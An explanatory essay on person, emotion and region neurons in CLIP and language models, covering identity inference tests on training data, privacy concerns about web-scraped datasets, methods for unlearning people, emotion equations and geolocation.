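Person neurons also occur in language models that handle only text. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for them in seven such models. For each of 200 popular people, places and other subjects, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and picked the neuron with the strongest and steadiest activation at the name. This procedure always returns a candidate, even if no neuron is dedicated to the subject. They therefore reversed the sign of each candidate's activation and checked whether the model lost its knowledge of that subject in particular.

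In the model with the clearest results, Qwen2.5-7B, 131 of the 200 candidates passed. When the researchers multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. In another test, they replaced the name in a question with the letter X and activated the missing subject's neuron at that position. The right answer then appeared among the model's top five predictions for 63 percent of the questions it could normally answer, compared with 2 percent when they activated a different subject's neuron.

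Yona and colleagues tested 48 people, gods and legendary figures, and 26 passed. Those who passed include Trump, Obama, Jesus and the wrestler Chris Jericho, while George Washington, George W. Bush and Muhammad failed. All are well known, so something besides fame must influence the result, though part of it may be noise because the test used only two questions per subject. The causal effects were weaker in the other six models.

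Some subjects share a neuron. The procedure picked the same one for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and the same one for Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair share a word and are also related in meaning, much as the word "spider" connects the animal to the superhero in CLIP.

### People without a neuron of their own

Goh and colleagues stress that the vast majority of the people CLIP recognizes have no dedicated neuron. CLIP represents them through combinations of neurons, which are often related to the person. In their example, CLIP represents Mike Pence partly through the Trump neuron, which responds to him, though less strongly than to Trump. Neurons that the researchers found for traits such as age, gender and facial hair could also contribute.

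An invented example with two neurons shows how this can work. Suppose the Trump neuron and a neuron for white hair have activations of 35 and 1 for a photograph of Trump, 10 and 8 for one of Pence, and 0 and 8 for one of a white-haired stranger. Each caption assigns a weight to each neuron, as in the approximation described earlier. Let these weights be 1 and −0.5 for "Donald Trump", 0.5 and 1 for "Mike Pence", and −0.5 and 1.5 for "a white-haired man". Multiplying activations by weights and adding the results gives these scores:

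| | "Donald Trump" | "Mike Pence" | "a white-haired man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of Trump | 34.5 | 18.5 | −16 |
| Photo of Pence | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| Photo of a stranger | −4 | 8 | 12 |

The right caption scores highest for every photograph, although neither neuron is specific to Pence. The two neurons would not distinguish him from any other white-haired politician in Trump's circle, so a real model needs many more neurons to tell such people apart. But with thousands of neurons, it can represent far more people than it has neurons.

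Searching neuron by neuron will therefore miss most of the people a model can identify. CLIP may be able to identify Pence's face even without a Pence neuron. Editing the model is also harder, because switching off the Trump neuron to stop the model from identifying Trump would also remove part of its representation of Pence, and might leave other neurons that still help to identify Trump.

Researchers can search for combinations of neurons with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of components, using only a few at a time. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 30,000 components on several transformer versions of CLIP, with 64 allowed to be active per image. Each component is a direction that can involve many of the model's original units, so a person with no dedicated neuron could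 in principle still have a component. But Dreyer and colleagues trained the autoencoders on ImageNet, whose categories are mostly kinds of objects and animals. Finding components for particular politicians or actors would probably require training on many pictures of them.

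## Recognizing faces and names, and the privacy risk

CLIP can identify some people from their faces, including people who have no dedicated neuron, even though nobody trained it specifically to do this. It learns to match these faces with names because many captions name the person in the picture. A user can then run zero-shot classification with a list of names instead of objects.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They gave CLIP a list of 100, 1,000 or 2,000 names and counted how often it ranked the right one first, in percent:

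| Image encoder | 100 names | 1,000 names | 2,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 59.2 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| RN50x64 | 56.4 | 39.5 | 38.4 |
| RN50x16 | 52.7 | 37.4 | 36.3 |
| RN50x4 | 52.8 | 38.1 | 37.3 |
| Random guessing | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Accuracy drops by about 15 points when the list grows from 100 names to 1,000, but only by about another point when it doubles to 2,000. If every added name were equally likely to be mistaken for the right one, doubling the list would have lowered accuracy by several points. CLIP therefore seems to link some faces to their names strongly enough to pick the right name from almost any list, and to link others weakly or not at all.

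Commercial products such as Google's Celebrity Recognition did better than CLIP. CelebA contains mostly lighter-skinned faces, so the averages may hide differences between groups. Radford and colleagues saw little reason to use CLIP for ordinary face recognition, but thought it could make niche kinds of surveillance easier because the user needs no training data. They also expected better models to need fewer photographs to link a face to a name.

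### Identity inference

If CLIP picks the right name for a face, its training data probably included that face with that name. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, turned this idea into a test called the identity inference attack. The tester could be a stranger or the person in the photographs. They need the person's name, several photographs and a way to submit images and phrases to the model, but not its weights or its training data. The test has five steps:

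1. The tester makes a list of 1,000 names that includes the real one. Hintersdorf and colleagues made up the others by combining common American first and last names.
2. The tester puts each name into 21 phrases, such as "a photo of X", "actor X" and "X at a gala".
3. For each phrase and each photograph, CLIP picks the name with the highest similarity.
4. For each phrase, the tester notes which name CLIP picked most often across the photographs.
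5. If that is the real name for at least one phrase, the tester concludes that the person was in the training data.

Here is an invented example with five photographs of a woman called Anna Keller and only two phrases:

| Phrase | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of X" | Anna Keller | Mary Jones | Anna Keller | Ruth Hill | Anna Keller | Anna Keller |
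| "X at a gala" | Ruth Hill | Mary Jones | Anna Keller | Ruth Hill | Ruth Hill | Ruth Hill |

The real name wins for one phrase, so the test counts her as a member of the training data, even though CLIP got her name right in only four of ten attempts. A stricter test could require the name to win for more phrases.

A random guess would be right once in a thousand times. Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that false positives are very unlikely, because chance would have to produce the same name for many photographs. This assumes the photographs are independent, but if CLIP misidentifies a person in one photograph, it will often do so again in the next. Testing CLIP on people known to be absent from the training data gives better evidence.

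People absent from the training data were hard to find. Hintersdorf and colleagues first tested three CLIP models that other researchers had trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image–text pairs. They searched the captions for 507 celebrities and found all of them. They then searched for 18 European celebrities who seemed less likely to appear on English-language websites, and eight were missing. The final test covered those eight and 144 people whose names appeared fewer than 300 times. With 30 photographs per person, it identified over 69 percent of the members and wrongly flagged none of the eight non-members. However, eight people are too few to establish a low error rate, because a test that wrongly flagged 31 percent of non-members would still get all eight right about one time in twenty.

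The second experiment had a better control group. Hintersdorf and colleagues trained their own models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 2.8 million image-caption pairs whose creators had replaced people's names with words such as "actor". They added captioned photographs of 100 celebrities and left out another 100. With 75 training photographs per person, the test correctly identified over 95 percent of the celebrities who had been added and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8 percent of those left out.

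With ten training photographs per person, the test found about two thirds of the members, and with just one it still found 24.9 percent. The models went through the training data 50 times, though, so even a single photograph came up repeatedly. In the largest LAION model, the test found about three in five of the people who appeared 25 to 50 times among the 400 million pairs.

Neither experiment included people whose names appeared in captions without a picture of them. CLIP might learn from such captions that a name belongs to an actor, and then pick that name for a photograph of someone at a premiere because the other 999 names are made up. The low error rates may not hold for such people.

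### From celebrities to private individuals

Hintersdorf and colleagues tested only public figures, partly to protect everyone else's privacy. A positive result reveals very little about a celebrity, since nearly all celebrities are in the data, but it could reveal much more about a private person. For example, if a hospital trained a model on patients with a particular disease, knowing that someone was in the training data would disclose their diagnosis.

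Private people appear in the kind of data used to train CLIP-type models. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a random 0.1 percent of CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image–text pairs. They estimate that the whole collection contains at least 136,000 images of résumés belonging to people they could also find elsewhere online. Their sample contained 142 items that linked a full name to someone's religion, race or sexual orientation, and 139 of these showed a face. Some of the people were celebrities, but one was a high school student who had given a news site a photograph from an LGBTQ event (the researchers disguised the student's details).

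Celebrities are much more common in the captions, and Donald Trump's name appears more than twice as often as any other living celebrity's. This fits Goh and colleagues' finding that every CLIP model they examined had a Trump neuron, although OpenAI trained those models on different data.

Nobody has measured how often a model trained on hundreds of millions of pairs learns a face from one captioned photograph. The 24.9 percent figure comes from a much smaller dataset. Even at that rate, the test would be unreliable for individuals. Suppose 1,000 private people take it, 100 of whom have one photograph each in the training data. The test would find about 25 of those 100. With a false-positive rate of 1.8 percent, it would also wrongly flag about 16 of the other 900, so roughly four in ten positive results would be wrong. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest people could use the test as evidence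 in court, but a single positive result would be weak evidence without other reasons to think the person was in the data.

The test also only checks names the tester already has. To identify a stranger, the tester would need a list that includes the stranger's name, and CLIP would need to have learned to connect that name with the stranger's face. A short list is sometimes enough, for instance if the tester knows a photograph shows one of a company's 50 employees. The background can narrow the list further, since CLIP can sometimes recognize where a photograph was taken.

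A dedicated face recognition system avoids many of these obstacles by comparing a face directly with labelled photographs, so it doesn't matter whether a caption in the training data named the person. *Towards Identity-Aware Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2024), for example, adapts CLIP to search for a given person in a given setting, and uses an off-the-shelf face recognition network to represent the person in the query.

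CLIP is therefore a poor choice for someone who wants to identify strangers. A more specific concern is that developers who build on its image encoder get some face recognition even if they don't want it. In *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, Cai, Tan and Asif (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures and uses a CLIP encoder to process them. The model correctly named ten very famous people in 99.5 percent of their photographs.

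### Memorization and tests without photographs

To link a face to a name, a model has to memorize something, because nothing about a stranger's face tells you what the person is called. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, measured memorization in CLIP by comparing a model $f$, trained on a particular image–text pair, with a model $g$, trained on otherwise the same data without that pair. For image $I$ and text $T$, the memorization score is

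$$M(I,T)=A_f(I,T)-A_g(I,T)$$

where $A$ is the similarity between the image and its text, minus their average similarities to unrelated texts and images. An easy pair, such as a clear photograph of a dog with the caption "a dog", scores well in both models, so the difference is small.

Wang and colleagues trained their models on photographs of everyday scenes and deliberately gave some of the photographs wrong captions. The wrongly captioned pairs had an average memorization score of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for correctly captioned pairs in the same model. Unusual images also had high scores, and the text encoder contributed more to memorization than the image encoder. Names may behave somewhat like wrong captions, since the rest of the data doesn't help predict either, but Wang and colleagues didn't test names.

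*Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer membership test that uses only a person's name. The test starts from random noise and adjusts it until its embedding is as close as possible to the name's embedding, much as feature visualization adjusts an image to excite a neuron. It repeats this from many random starting points, then measures how close the results come to the name's embedding on average and how much they differ from one another. If the model has learned the person, the results should be closer and more consistent than they are for meaningless strings of letters. The tester needs access to the model's gradients, which in practice usually means having its weights.

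On models with ResNet-50 and RN50x4 encoders, the test was right for 90 to 95 percent of people, half of whom were in the training data. On ViT-B/32, a transformer, it was right for only 68 to 69 percent. The test may also partly detect whether the name appeared in the training data at all, with or without a face. Cheng and colleagues trained all these models themselves and consider audits of public LAION models unreliable, because nobody can be sure who is missing from the data. They reran the photograph-based test with three pictures per person and identified only about 40 percent of the people in the training data, though the accuracy they report is inconsistent with the rerun's other figures.

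### Restrictions on data, access and use

Developers can try to keep identities out of the training data. CommonPool's download script blurs faces by default, and the dataset's creators found that models trained on the blurred images did about as well on their benchmarks. But users can switch the blurring off, and Hong and colleagues estimate that the face detector misses faces in at least 100 million images. Most of those faces are small, but some are large and clear.

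Conceptual Captions removed names instead. Hintersdorf and colleagues doubt this is enough, because a caption can also identify someone by a job, a film role or a username.

A company can also withhold the model itself. When OpenAI released RN50x4 in March 2021, it was still deciding whether to release larger versions, though it didn't mention face recognition as a reason. Withholding them would have done little to stop people from using CLIP to name celebrities. RN50x4 was right 52.8 percent of the time when choosing among 100 names, about six points less than ViT-L/14, which OpenAI has since released.

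Privacy law may impose further limits. Hong and colleagues argue that the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, covers photographs of identifiable people even when anyone can view them online. A company subject to the GDPR that trains a model on CommonPool would need a legal basis for using these photographs and would have to respond when people asked to see or delete their data. For biometric data used to identify people, the company would usually need explicit consent, which would be nearly impossible to collect from millions of strangers. Laws in California and Oregon exempt much publicly available information, though Oregon requires consent for biometric data and for data about young children. This is the researchers' reading of the law, and they cite no ruling on a CLIP model. There is a precedent in ordinary face recognition, where the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the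 company behind the photo app Ever to delete models it had trained on users' pictures without their specific consent.

### Removing a person from a trained model

Retraining CLIP after every deletion request would be extremely expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to edit a finished model. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (Hintersdorf, Struppek et al., 2023) adapts the backdoor attack, in which an attacker trains a model to respond in a hidden way to a chosen trigger, and uses a person's name as the trigger. A few minutes of extra training make the text encoder give a caption containing that name the same embedding as the caption with "human" in its place, while the embeddings of other captions stay roughly the same. After the researchers removed 64 names from a ViT-B/32 model, identity inference no longer identified any of those people, and accuracy on a version of ImageNet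 fell by less than one percentage point.

Removing faces was harder than removing names. Hintersdorf and colleagues trained the image encoder to give every photograph of a chosen person the average embedding of many people's faces. This worked for one or two people, but identity inference began to succeed again as they removed more. Removing 64 people also lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.7 points. One likely reason faces are harder to remove is that they change with angle, lighting and age, while a name is usually spelled the same way. Another is that different faces have similar embeddings, so it is hard to change one person's without disturbing others. When the researchers edited both encoders, identity inference failed for everyone they had removed.

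Editing only the text encoder may leave other ways to identify a person. Hintersdorf and colleagues suspect that someone could still find Arnold Schwarzenegger by asking for "Terminator". Filtering names out of users' requests would have the same weakness, and anyone distributing the model would have to include with it a list of the people who had asked to be removed.

To remove a person from CLIP, Cai and colleagues change a single layer of the model. They find a layer that strongly affects how well the person's photographs match their captions but has little effect on other pairs, then adjust it just enough to break the match. On average, CLIP's accuracy at naming the removed person fell from 73 percent to zero, while its accuracy across 100 celebrities fell only from 61.4 to 58.3 percent. In LLaVA-1.5, the same method reduced correct naming from 99.5 to 2.8 percent, but the side effects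 were larger. The average score on one test of visual perception fell by about an eighth.

For each person, Cai and colleagues used 1,000 to 6,000 captioned photographs from LAION-400M. Most private people have far fewer. The backdoor method is more practical for private people because it needs only about 30 photographs to remove a face and only the name to edit the text encoder.

Cai and colleagues say they can't claim to have erased anyone completely, since an attacker might still recover the information. Researchers also need to check for removal in more than one way, because a model may stop giving a person's name but still answer yes when a question suggests it. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore tests models on people such as the football manager Alex Ferguson with an open question, a reworded version of it, and a yes-or-no question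 that includes the name.

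## Emotion neurons and how they combine

Captions often mention how the people in a picture seem to feel, and a small change in someone's expression can change what the picture means. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP's image encoder has dozens of neurons for emotions and other states of mind. English has far more words for feelings than the encoder has neurons for them, so the encoder has to represent many feelings with combinations of neurons.

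### What emotion neurons respond to

Most emotion neurons respond to facial expressions and body language in people and animals, and to drawings and written words. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to pictures of words such as "joy". The surprise neuron responds to shocked faces, even when something covers most of the face, and to slang such as "OMG!" and "WTF".

The text encoder provides a separate check on these names. Goh and colleagues searched for the text that each neuron supports most. All three strings they published for the happiness neuron contained "smile", and one of the strings for a shock neuron began with "omg!".

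Some neurons respond to scenes that suggest a state of mind. A "creative" neuron, for example, responds to art studios. Creativity isn't usually considered an emotion, but Goh and colleagues included the neuron because creativity appears on some emotion wheels, which are charts that arrange words for feelings, and because the neuron seems to help with captions about feelings. Other neurons are much narrower, such as one for silly expressions that responds most to peace signs and "duckface", a pout people make in selfies.

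A few neurons that mainly respond to something else also help to represent an emotion. A neuron for jail contributes to "persecuted", one for question marks contributes to "curious", and one for pornography seems to contribute to sexual arousal. A researcher who looked only at the images that most activate the jail neuron would see prisons and probably miss its connection to an emotion. The number of emotion neurons therefore depends on whether one classifies neurons by what activates them or by which captions they support.

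### The mental illness neuron

One neuron responds to a broad category of mental states. Goh and colleagues call it the "mental illness" neuron and studied it with the same blind labelling they used for the Trump neuron.

One neuron in CLIP responds most strongly to images related to mental illness, especially those containing words for negative states, such as "depression", "anxiety" and "lonely". Words related to treatment, such as "therapy" and "psychology", and insults such as "psycho" have the same effect. At low to middling activations, the images show common negative emotions such as sadness. Sad or stressed faces and pictures of drugs also activate the neuron, but more weakly than the words do. Images of exercise, sports and music events produce the most negative activations. Photographs of pets and travel also tend to produce activations below zero.

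This pattern makes sense for a network that learned from captions, because people use "depressed" for a bad day as well as for an illness. But the neuron's name is misleading for most of its activity. Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, so the neuron probably responds to ordinary unhappiness more often than to anything clinical. It would also be a poor tool for finding mentally ill people, because a low threshold would pick out people who look sad and a high one would mostly pick out pictures of text, such as a poster about therapy.

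The importance of words at the strong end also makes it unclear whether the neuron detects a subject or just its vocabulary. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested this in language models, using passages that conveyed emotion through the situation without naming it. Even models with a billion parameters detected emotional passages almost perfectly, but they identified the particular emotion less reliably. The mental illness neuron responds to sad faces, so it doesn't depend entirely on words, but this response isn't evidence that it can distinguish illness from sadness without them.

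In captions, the neuron contributes to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad". Goh and colleagues think it combines with other emotion neurons to separate healthy from unhealthy versions of a feeling.

### Emotion equations

To find out how CLIP represents emotions that have no neuron of their own, Goh and colleagues started from captions and worked back to the neurons:

1. They took a list of emotion words from a "feeling wheel" published in 1982 to help people become more aware of their emotions.
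2. They put each word into three phrases: "i am feeling X", "Me feeling X on my face" and "a photo of me with a X expression on my face".
3. For each phrase, they used caption attribution to calculate how much each neuron counts for or against it. This gives a vector $a=Wx_{\text{text}}$ with one weight per neuron.
4. They trained a sparse logistic regression, a classifier that uses only a few neurons, to tell from $a$ which emotion word the phrase contained.
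5. They removed neurons that respond to bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring letters or words, from the results by hand.

In its standard form, logistic regression gives emotion $e$ the probability

$$P(e\mid a)=\frac{\exp(\beta_e^{\top}a)}{\sum_{e'}\exp(\beta_{e'}^{\top}a)}$$

where $\beta_e$ holds the classifier's weights for that emotion. The few neurons with non-zero weights form an "equation", with a plus sign for positive weights and a minus sign for negative ones. Goh and colleagues give these examples:

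| Emotion | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |
| Interested | question mark + heart |
| Inquisitive | question mark + shocked |
| Surprised | celebration + shock |

The equations for emotions can also include neurons for physical objects and periods of history. "Powerful" includes a lightning neuron, "let down" a neuron for destruction, and "embarrassed" a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012. Some equations include neurons for groups of people, which raises concerns about bias.

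OpenAI's announcement post, *multimodal neurons*, describes the concepts as forming "a simple algebra". This algebra can be crude. For example, Goh and colleagues point out that subtracting sickness from "intimate" leaves out intimate moments with a sick loved one.

The equations are also easy to misread as complete recipes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier scores "calm" as 2 × relaxed − grumpy, "bored" as relaxed + grumpy, and "angry" as 2 × grumpy − relaxed, where "relaxed" and "grumpy" are neurons.

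| Word in the phrase | Relaxed | Grumpy | Face | "Calm" score | "Bored" score | "Angry" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Bored | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Angry | 0 | 5 | 6 | −5 | 5 | 10 |

The correct word gets the highest score in every row. The face neuron has the largest attribution for "bored", but it appears in none of the equations because it has the same attribution for all three words. An equation therefore shows the neurons that distinguish an emotion from the others on the list, and a different list could produce a different equation. The celebration neuron may appear in the equation for "surprised" mainly because it separates that word from less pleasant kinds of shock.

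Cleaning the equations by hand weakens the evidence further. Bigram neurons probably turned up because they recognize letters, which helps CLIP match a picture of the written word "bored" to the caption "i am feeling bored". Removing them makes the equations easier to read, but it may also remove neurons that CLIP relies on. Goh and colleagues don't report how many they removed or how well the cleaned equations distinguish the emotions. The equations are good evidence that the listed neurons help CLIP match images to those words, but weak evidence that CLIP represents emotions using only such easily interpreted neurons.

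The blank-image check described earlier supports the more modest reading. It changed only the top neuron for each word, so it doesn't show that "relaxed" and "grumpy" combine to produce "bored", or that "sick" counts against "intimate".

Switching neurons off while a model processes real inputs would be a stronger test. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) describes such a test on three models that interpret speech. With the neurons selected for one emotion switched off, the models became much worse at recognizing that emotion but still recognized others largely as well as before. Amplifying the same neurons pushed the models' answers toward that emotion. A similar experiment in CLIP could switch off the "relaxed" and "grumpy" neurons, separately and together, and measure how well pictures of bored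 people still match the word "bored".

### The emotion atlas

Goh and colleagues also looked for patterns across all the emotion words at once. They used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table $A$ as the product of two smaller ones:

$$A\approx HF,\qquad H\ge 0,\; F\ge 0$$

If each row of $A$ is the attribution vector for an emotion word, each row of $F$ is a factor, a pattern of neurons that several words share. $H$ records how much of each factor a word contains. $F$ and $H$ have no negative entries, so factors can add to one another but not cancel. The researcher chooses how many factors to use. Goh and colleagues colored each word by its mix of factors and call the resulting map an atlas of complex emotions.

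With two factors, the atlas roughly reproduced valence and arousal, which psychologists often use to describe moods. Valence is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how intense it is, so terror and excitement are similar in arousal but opposite in valence. With seven factors, it came close to a familiar list of emotions (happy, surprised, sad, bad, disgusted, fearful and angry), except that "disgusted" was replaced by a group related to affection that included "valued", "loving", "lonely" and "insignificant". Being loved and being lonely feel very different, but people mention them in similar contexts, which fits Goh and colleagues' view of the neurons as visual versions of topics.

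The resemblance to psychology is less impressive because the emotion words came from a feeling wheel, and a method that only groups related words would recover some of the wheel's structure. The attribution vectors also come from captions alone. Each is a text embedding multiplied by the same matrix $W$, so phrases with similar embeddings get similar attributions. Much of the atlas may therefore reflect how the text encoder arranges emotion words. Applying the same factorization to the text embeddings would show how much the image neurons add.

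Later work on a language model supports this caution. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions, and used its internal activations to find a direction for each emotion. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, the main axis of variation had a correlation of 0.81 with valence, and the second had one of 0.66 with arousal. This comparison is more precise than the one for CLIP's atlas, but Sofroniew and colleagues don't consider the result very surprising, and expect that a simple model of word meanings might show similar structure.

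Networks can pick up information about valence and arousal without language. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, used the activations of 72 networks trained to recognize objects to predict how people would rate 900 images. The average correlation with the human ratings was 0.66 for valence and 0.69 for arousal. These ratings describe how the viewer feels, which can differ from how someone in the picture feels. Even so, finding the two axes in CLIP isn't strong evidence that its captions taught it a theory of emotion.

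An emotion atlas built from pictures might also differ from one built from text. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, derived directions for six emotions from stories and from images in three recent models. For the same emotion in the same model, the cosine similarity between the story direction and the image direction was only 0.15 to 0.31. The two were still related, because adding a story direction while a model processed a face changed which emotion it reported about as effectively as adding an image direction did. Valence was fairly stable across sets of stories and images, but arousal varied more. With one set of face photographs, disgust moved closer to happiness and fear closer to anger.

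### Whether expressions reveal feelings

Goh and colleagues say that emotion neurons respond to cues associated with an emotion, which don't necessarily match anyone's mental state. The findings in this section don't show that CLIP can tell what a person feels, because a neuron may misidentify a cue, and even a correctly identified cue may be misleading.

For the second problem, they cite *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of the evidence on facial expressions. Inferring happiness from a smile requires the probability that someone is happy given that they are smiling, $P(\text{happy}\mid\text{smile})$. The inference is justified only if people smile reliably when happy and rarely at other times, across situations and cultures. Researchers also need independent evidence that the person is happy.

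The evidence falls well short of this. Barrett and colleagues cite an analysis of 47 studies in which people made the expected face in an average of only 19 percent of emotional events. Most studies didn't report how often people made the same face when they didn't feel the emotion. In one study of judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight of 55 smiled in the way psychologists associate with real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

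Both rates matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are happy, and 20 percent of the happy people and 10 percent of the others are smiling. Then 40 happy people and 80 others are smiling, so a third of the smiling people are happy. Smiling raises the chance that someone is happy from 20 to 33 percent, but most guesses that a smiling person is happy would be wrong.

The psychologists Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner are more optimistic about what expressions convey. In an accompanying article, summarized in the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, they argue that people express more than 20 emotions through the face, voice and body together, and that these expressions vary with culture and situation. Both sides agree that a face alone is not enough to show what someone feels.

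CLIP's emotion neurons respond to posture, setting and words as well as faces. People use context too. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, they judged photographs of actors' faces differently when they could also read the scenario the actor was portraying. But training rewards CLIP for matching a picture to its caption, whether or not the caption describes the person's feelings correctly. Many online photographs are also posed, and Barrett and colleagues found that posed faces fit the stereotypes much better than spontaneous ones. Context can also be misleading, since a miserable shopper under a Christmas decoration that spells "joy" could activate the happiness neuron without smiling.

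## Region neurons and locating photographs

Captions often depend on where a picture comes from. Those for pictures from Canada are more likely to mention blizzards, for example, and those for pictures from Australia are more likely to mention Vegemite, a yeast spread. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP's image encoder has neurons for many parts of the world, and called them region neurons. CLIP can also locate many photographs, sometimes more precisely than these neurons would suggest.

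### What region neurons respond to

A region neuron responds to many kinds of evidence for the same place, including the names of its countries and cities, its architecture, wildlife and distinctive clothing, its prominent public figures, and the faces of its most common ethnic group. If the region doesn't use the Roman alphabet, the neuron also responds to the local script. Goh and colleagues found no sign that CLIP understands words in Arabic, Chinese or Japanese script, but the script's appearance is enough to activate the matching region neuron.

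Region neurons respond to the right part of an unlabeled world map. The response seems strongest around distinctive stretches of coast, such as the Gulf of Carpentaria in northern Australia or the Gulf of Guinea in Africa. Maps are an imperfect test because neurons for small places such as New York may not respond to a map of the whole world, and other neurons may respond weakly to part of a map by chance. Goh and colleagues therefore also checked whether a neuron responded to the same region on several maps and to the names of places there.

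Region neurons represent areas of very different sizes. One responds to bears, moose, coniferous forests and the whole northern third of a world map, so it seems to represent the Northern Hemisphere. Others represent continents, countries, parts of countries such as the US West Coast, or single cities.

Region neurons form a partial hierarchy, in which a broad neuron often stays inactive when a picture points clearly to a smaller region that has its own neuron. The United States neuron, for instance, generally doesn't respond to pictures that activate the West Coast neuron. Someone who used the United States neuron alone to find American photographs would therefore miss many from California. The Europe neuron, however, does respond to the names of European cities.

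Different CLIP models have neurons for different regions. Every model that Goh and colleagues examined has an Australia neuron, but some seem to have no neuron for the United Kingdom, and in those models the Europe neuron appears to cover it. They doubt that the number of pictures from each place fully explains this. They guess that models vary more in how they represent a region that belongs to a natural larger group, like the UK, than one that is both a country and a continent, like Australia. Africa fits this idea, since some models have one neuron for the whole continent and others have several. But they examined only four models, all trained on the same data, so the idea remains largely untested.

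### How many neurons are regional

Goh and colleagues estimate that about 4 percent of neurons are regional. They took the five English words that most activated each neuron when shown as images, and checked them against a list of geographic words. The list contained the names of continents, countries, provinces and cities, the related adjectives and names for inhabitants, and currencies.

In RN50x4, 64 of the 2,560 neurons, or 2.5 percent, had all five of their top words on the list of geographic words. The share in other CLIP models was between 2 and 4 percent. This strict count misses neurons whose top words only suggest a place, such as "hockey" for a Canada neuron, "volkswagen" for a German one and "palm" for an equatorial one. Goh and colleagues therefore grouped the neurons by how many of their five words were geographic, and estimated what share of each group was regional. For example,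 if a group of 200 neurons had two geographic words each, and about one in ten seemed regional, that group would add 20 to the total.

Under a fairly conservative definition, about 4 percent of the neurons, or roughly 100 in RN50x4, are region neurons. A looser definition could give as much as 8 percent. The difference depends partly on whether to count neurons that mainly represent something else but also respond to a place. An entrepreneurship neuron responds to California on a map, a neuron for cold responds to the Arctic, and an angel neuron responds to both California and the words "Los Angeles". Some links of this kind reflect prejudice, such as those between immigration and Latin America and between terrorism and the Middle East.

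### The Africa neurons

RN50x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa, although Goh and colleagues had feared that a model trained on English captions would treat the continent as a single place. They estimate that about 4 percent of the model's region neurons are for Africa, which has about 20 percent of the world's land and 15 percent of its people. Many Western countries have a neuron of their own, and some have neurons for regions within the country. One of the first images the researchers synthesized for the South African neuron contained the word "Imbewu", which they learned was the name of a South African television drama.

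"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" closely examines one of the three neurons for regions of Africa, the one that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". The paper's names for these neurons are only approximate, and it calls this one the East Africa neuron although Ghana is in West Africa.

In Cammarata's conditional probability plot for this neuron, the strongest activations came from flags, country names, maps, website domains, mobile phone companies and television networks. Medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on ethnicity. This was the first neuron the team had studied closely whose medium and strong activations had such clearly different causes.

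Goh and colleagues suggest that this is because every picture of a person gives some indication of ethnicity, which is weak evidence for a region, while flags are rare but strong evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 2 percent of pictures relate to the region. People of African descent appear in 60 percent of those pictures and 6 percent of all others, while one of the region's flags appears in 3 percent of those pictures and 0.01 percent of all others. A picture of a person of African descent then has a 17 percent chance of relating to the region, compared with 86 percent for a picture with a flag. But there are about 100 times as many pictures of such people as pictures of flags, so people account for far more of the images that activate the neuron.

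Someone who looked only at the top images would conclude that the neuron represents African countries and miss its most common use. A photograph of a Black family in Chicago could produce a medium activation even though nothing in the photograph relates to Africa.

The neuron's activation is negative for people of non-African descent and for symbols of other countries, such as the British flag. Many of the most negative values come from military vehicles and handguns. Goh and colleagues speculate that CLIP may have learned this because Ghana is more peaceful than most African countries. A simpler explanation is that captions for pictures of weapons tend to mention other places. Goh and colleagues looked at the other two Africa neurons too, but felt they lacked the cultural knowledge to interpret the differences.

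### CLIP's first geolocation tests

CLIP's developers noticed early on that it could recognize many places. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes two tests of this ability.

The first used Country211, a set of photographs from 211 countries. In zero-shot classification, RN50x4 picked the right country for 20.2 percent of the photographs and ViT-L/14 for 32.7 percent, compared with about 0.5 percent for guessing. A linear probe trained on 43,200 labelled photographs raised these figures to 30.3 and 42.9 percent. The image encoder's activations therefore contain information about location that CLIP doesn't fully use when it compares a photograph with the names of countries.

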